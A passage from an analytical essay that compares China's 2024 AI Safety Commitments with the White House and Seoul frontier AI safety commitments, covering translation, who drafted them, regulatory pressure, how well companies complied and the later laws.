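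In English, Commitment V promises information on a model's "capabilities", the word used in the Seoul and White House commitments. The Chinese version of the 2025 Framework has 功能, which usually means "functions", so the English translation can make the texts look more alike than they are. A list of functions might include summarising documents, while a report on capabilities might describe how well the model writes malicious code. The other items in Commitment V, suitable fields and limitations, do match in Chinese.

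The Seoul text came seven months before the Chinese one, so it could have been a source. The White House text and TC260's framework also came earlier, so the dates do not make Seoul a more likely source than either of them.

Contact between the two groups is somewhat better evidence. Zhipu signed in Seoul before it signed the 2024 Commitments, so at least one company in the Chinese group already knew the foreign text. Others may have known it too, because the organisers of the Seoul document had approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the Seoul list by 7 February 2025. They joined about six weeks after signing at home, so their signatures do not prove that they knew the Seoul text in December. Their joining partly fulfilled Singer's hope that more Chinese firms would sign before the Paris summit, although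 14 of the original 17 signatories of the 2024 Commitments had still not done so.

The companies' knowledge would matter most if they had helped to write the text, but CAICT credits only itself. CAICT's own account of Seoul is therefore the most direct evidence of contact, and it contains what may be the best clue in Singer's favour. CAICT translates the Seoul title as 前沿人工智能安全承诺, "Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and the Chinese document has the same title without "frontier" (人工智能安全承诺). CAICT calls the American document a "voluntary letter of commitment" (自愿承诺书). The match with Seoul could be a coincidence, since every word in the title is common in Chinese policy. But it links the Chinese text to Seoul in a way that red-teaming and transparency do not, and omitting "frontier" fits a document that covers ordinary AI products as well as the most advanced models.

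## Organisers, audiences and consequences in China and the West

The 2024 Commitments and the Western texts overlap in wording, but the pledges may differ in practice because companies can make the same promise under very different conditions. One company may sign because a regulator is investigating it, another because its competitors have signed. The table compares the 2024 Commitments, the Western texts and the earlier Chinese conventions on five points. The earlier conventions vary a lot, so their column gives the usual case.

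| | Earlier Chinese conventions | 2024 Commitments | White House and Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened and drafted | An association or institute close to a regulator, often with companies | CAICT, through AIIA | Governments; under Seoul, each company also writes its own framework |
| Whom the text addresses | The state, the industry and the public | Society; in English, the "global community" | The public and governments |
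| Threat behind it | Ranges from none to antitrust fines | Nothing specific | A planned executive order (White House); little (Seoul) |
| What follows signature | Possible warning, censure or expulsion | Disclosures collected by CAICT | Scoring by outside researchers |
| Whether it turns into law | Sometimes, and loosely | No known case | In part, in California and the EU |

### Who holds the pen, and who can refuse

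State involvement alone does not distinguish the Chinese pledges from the Western ones, because governments or their institutes helped bring about pledges in all three groups. The UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured" the Seoul Commitments, and the White House had used the same word for its own set in 2023. In China, CAICT led the drafting of the 2016 data-flow conventions, had a leading part in the July 2021 antitrust convention, and wrote the 2024 Commitments.

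CAICT's January 2026 report groups the 2024 Commitments and the Seoul Commitments together as examples of industry forming a "consensus on self-discipline" (自律共识). It also names Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body, as the publisher of the Seoul text. On this account, a state institute published a pledge and companies signed it, which is roughly what CAICT does in China. CAICT has an interest in the comparison because it makes CAICT's role look like normal international practice.

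The White House seems to have controlled the wording of its voluntary commitments about as firmly as CAICT did in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scope changed between the first two rounds of signing. In July 2023 the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Several September signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were unlikely to overtake GPT-4, so the July version would have required very little of them. The companies may have negotiated the change.

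For the Seoul Commitments, the two governments published a short common text, and each company then has to write its own safety framework, including the thresholds. If a company keeps this promise, outsiders have a long document they can hold it to. Companies that signed only the 2024 Commitments do not have to write such a document.

Companies can also refuse a Western government. The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer, but only Zhipu signed there. He adds that the others may still have been interested. Apple signed the White House commitments in July 2024, a year after the first group. No penalty for staying out is known in either case, and Britain and South Korea had few means of punishing a Chinese developer.

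The Chinese record is mixed. In April 2021, days after the Alibaba fine, all 34 companies sent SAMR the letters it had asked for. Baichuan and Moonshot did not sign the 2024 Commitments and are not known to have faced any consequences. This is weak evidence that refusing was safe, because AIIA may never have asked them to sign. But it suggests that the organisers could accept an incomplete list, which SAMR apparently could not.

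The larger difference is how much a company that refuses to sign still needs from the state. A Chinese developer has to register a public chatbot with the authorities and may want a certificate from CAICT. An American developer in 2023 did not need a licence to release a model, although one that hoped for federal contracts also had reason to please the White House. A cautious Chinese company might sign even though CAICT does not decide on registration and there is no sign that anyone threatened to withhold it.

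### One text for two audiences

In CnAISDA's bilingual text of the 2025 Framework, the Chinese and English versions are aimed at somewhat different readers. The differences extend beyond the clause on trust and are clearest in the preamble and the seventh commitment.

| Chinese text | Literal meaning | Published English |
|---|---|---|
| 社会信任 | society's trust | "the trust of the international community" |
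| 社会各界监督 | supervision by all parts of society | "the oversight of all stakeholders" |
| 智能鸿沟 | the intelligence divide | "the global intelligence divide" |

Two of these translations add an international element that the Chinese lacks, which is better evidence of a deliberate choice than one loose translation would be. "Stakeholders" is also a choice. The Chinese text uses its own word for stakeholders (利益攸关方) in Commitment V, so the drafters could have used it in the preamble. Instead, they wrote that they accept supervision by all parts of society, which is close to what signatories of ISC's 2002 pledge accepted. Chinese readers will recognise this formula from self-discipline conventions, while the English version gives foreign readers the vocabulary of international AI governance.

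The difference between the Chinese and English texts may go back to the first version, since the English text from the China AI Industry Alliance already appeals to the global community. The 2024 Chinese text probably also refers to society's trust, judging by the later Framework, which repeats most of the 2024 promises almost unchanged. If it mentioned the world instead, the drafters were addressing foreigners even in Chinese and dropped that reference seven months later.

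The 2024 Commitments do not mention regulators in either Chinese or English. Unlike the signatories of ISC's 2003 news pledge, their signatories do not promise to obey the law or accept the government's administration. The Western texts mention governments more openly. In the full White House text, companies describe their promises as consistent with existing laws and agree to work closely with governments, including the US government. Under the Seoul Commitments, companies take advice on thresholds from their home governments where appropriate.

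Chinese regulators are still an audience, even though the text doesn't promise to obey them or report to them. MIIT's own institute wrote the text and collects the disclosures, so the ministry can learn what it wants without a reporting clause. The drafters may also have seen no need to repeat duties that binding rules already impose. A promise of obedience would also have made the document look less voluntary to foreigners.

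CAICT's notice about the Framework gives a better idea of how its domestic and foreign audiences were connected. CAICT presented the text at a session where a vice mayor of Shanghai and an official from the state planning agency spoke, and where the four Turing Award winners present included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The notice, as reposted with the text from CnAISDA, reports that international colleagues highly appreciated how "China" had actively encouraged its leading AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments. Writing in Chinese, CAICT was telling domestic readers, who surely included officials, that foreigners approved. In the sentence reporting that approval, it both called the commitments voluntary and credited the country with promoting them, apparently seeing no tension between the two.

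It is unclear from the wording which audience mattered more to CAICT. Foreign approval was useful abroad, and at home it showed that CAICT was doing its job. Foreign approval mattered less for the earlier conventions. ISC published an English version of its 2002 pledge, but the foreign reaction was mostly hostile. The 2021 antitrust letters were addressed to SAMR and the Chinese public.

### The threat of regulation

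When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order on AI. The companies therefore faced a mild version of the shadow of hierarchy. They knew that binding measures might follow whether or not they signed, and they could hope to influence those measures by showing what they already did.

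The British and South Korean governments behind the Seoul Commitments had less leverage over the signatories, most of which were based in neither country. According to CAICT, the British parliament had taken an AI bill only as far as its first reading in the House of Lords by March 2025. Bengio welcomed the promises but said that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

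SAMR's threat in April 2021, days after the Alibaba fine, was far more immediate than any pressure that preceded the 2024 Commitments. The Party had called for AI oversight systems in July 2024, but there was no known draft rule on severe AI risks that the government could drop if the companies signed. The rules on public chatbots already applied to everyone and stayed in place.

On this point the 2024 Commitments are closer to the Seoul commitments than to the platform letters. However, Chinese regulators can act quickly without a new law, as the CAC did against Toutiao in 2018. A Chinese company that remembers this may take a request from a ministry's institute more seriously than an American company would take one from a British minister.

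### How well companies kept their Western promises

Neither the White House nor the Seoul text contains a penalty. Outside researchers have done most of the checking, and their results are mediocre.

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions, about cybersecurity, insider threats and staff access. They scored 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

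The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and the eight that followed in September averaged 45. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

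Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where eleven scored zero. The average for this commitment is 17 per cent in the abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results section. The lower figure must be nearer the truth, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators. Together they can have earned no more than 10 of the 48 available points, or 21 per cent.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Most of the commitments do not require a company to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no such models and passed automatically. The scores also cannot show that a company acted because of its promise.

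Wang and colleagues blame the problem partly on the design of the commitments, since the White House created no mechanism to monitor them or inform the public about them. Among other things, they suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing and that outsiders be able to verify it. CAICT's disclosures of July 2025 came close to such a report, but they were too general to verify, so outside verification is still missing in China too.

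The Seoul Commitments are easier to check because they include one concrete task with a deadline: publishing a safety framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tracked compliance and found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists six companies as having met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short.

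By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

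The researchers say that low marks are to be expected when they hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The findings on wording are more useful. Many companies write that they "may consider" a serious step such as a pause, often without making clear who would decide. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. The thresholds that distinguish the Seoul Commitments from the Chinese text on paper are therefore often vague in practice, though still more specific than a "realistic" baseline.

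### The Chinese companies that signed in Seoul

Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul Commitments: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. None had published a framework by December 2025, according to both Stelling and colleagues and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests AI models. Elmgren and colleagues had already written in October that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul promise. Twelve of the seventeen other signatories had published a framework. Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were among those that had not, so companies outside China also missed the deadline, and with only three Chinese signatories it is hard to conclude more.

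All three also signed the 2024 Commitments, so we can roughly compare how the same companies acted under two pledges. At least one of them answered CAICT's request for information for its website but did not keep its Seoul promise, unless all three are among the four signatories that apparently gave CAICT no information.

A domestic institute may have more influence than two foreign governments, but this doesn't prove it, because the tasks were very different. CAICT asked companies to describe their existing practices, while a Seoul framework requires a company to say when it would stop. A company could reasonably do the first and avoid the second, regardless of who asked.

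Wider ratings show a similar overlap between countries. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found a substantial gap between the top three companies and the next tier. That tier consisted of Zhipu (under its newer name Z.ai), DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the American companies xAI and Meta. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul, while xAI and Meta signed and published frameworks, so signing does not seem to have moved a company out of the lower group.

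### Two American changes in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had used as its Seoul framework and which included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The new policy dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). SaferAI had given the earlier policy its highest score.

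The Seoul text, as published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains why. It is doubtful whether this covers giving up the pause itself, since the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks is the core of the document. No government is known to have objected.

This change narrows the gap with the 2024 Commitments, whose signatories never promised to halt. But Anthropic's old policy was public, so outsiders could see what the company had dropped. A signatory of the 2024 Commitments can lower its risk baseline without outsiders knowing. A company might therefore prefer the vaguer kind of promise, because nobody can accuse it of retreating from a baseline it never published.

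The second change was the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

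Of the American pledges, this one in some ways looks most like a Chinese convention. Executives signed a common text in front of the head of government, who promised to appoint a supervisor, and a Chinese state broadcaster called it 自律 (self-discipline). For the 2023 commitments, the only supervision was the White House's statement that it would remind companies of their responsibilities. Any company that stayed away would have stood out, as the platforms would have in April 2021, so the signatures may be weak evidence of the companies' intentions.

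However, the threat behind the accord is much weaker than in 2021. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI. The accord also has an external auditor, whereas under the Chinese conventions an association or institute close to the regulator does any checking. If the auditors are independent and publish what they find, the accord could produce better evidence than any pledge discussed so far, but it is too early to know whether they will.

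### From pledge to law

The companies intended the White House commitments to last only until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. President Biden issued his executive order soon after they were made, and the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments. No federal law has replaced them, so by their own terms they are probably still in effect. The 2024 Commitments have no clause that ends them when new regulations come into force. Their drafters were adding a pledge to existing rules and did not present it as a substitute for future ones.

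US states and the European Union have moved faster than the US federal government. California's SB-53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish frameworks for managing risk, including for models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as one. CAICT notes that New York's governor signed a law on the most advanced models in December 2025.

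In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. According to Stelling and colleagues, legislators increasingly use the companies' frameworks as a source and point of reference. This link is firmer than in most of the Chinese cases, where a convention and a later rule often share only a subject. Anthropic and OpenAI had such policies before the Seoul summit, so the link does not mean that the summit produced these laws. The Seoul commitments spread the practice, and legislators then made it compulsory for some companies.

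Companies may also write less in their frameworks if they can be fined for breaking them. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate, shorter "Frontier Compliance Framework", whose title suggests that Anthropic wrote it with legal duties in mind. SaferAI chose to score Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. If other companies do the same as Anthropic, their binding frameworks could promise less than their voluntary ones.

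Europe has a pledge that looks even more like a Chinese convention. In September 2024 more than a hundred companies signed up to the AI Pact, according to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). They agreed to start applying the principles of the AI Act before it took effect. The Commission, which had proposed the Act, organised the pledge, and the signatories included telecoms companies, banks and carmakers. Chinese regulators have for years gathered mixed groups of companies in the same way to promise conduct that a law already describes. But the Pact prepared companies for duties with a known date, whereas a Chinese company often has to guess whether a rule will follow.

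No Chinese rule is known to draw on the 2024 Commitments. CAICT's January 2026 report reviews a year of official activity, including draft measures on AI ethics from MIIT and other departments, draft rules on humanlike AI, and a plan for safety standards in industry, but does not trace any of them to the Commitments. This omission is some evidence that the Commitments did not influence them, since CAICT would have had strong reason to mention that its pledge had influenced a rule.

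The nearest thing to a successor is a technical standard for the industry on managing the risks of AI systems, which CAICT is leading work on. Its specific requirements on organisation, processes and risk control overlap with Commitment I, though CAICT does not say that one came from the other. Companies usually follow such a standard voluntarily unless a regulator or customer insists on it, but a standard can at least define what a proper safety team has to do.

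Singer suggested in January 2025 that AIIA's involvement could foreshadow regulation, as he thought it had with recommendation algorithms. So far, Western practice has foreshadowed regulation more than AIIA's text has. California's law came about sixteen months after the Seoul summit, while China still has no counterpart to that law almost two years after AIIA released its text. Chinese regulators may yet adopt parts of AIIA's text, and would not necessarily cite it.
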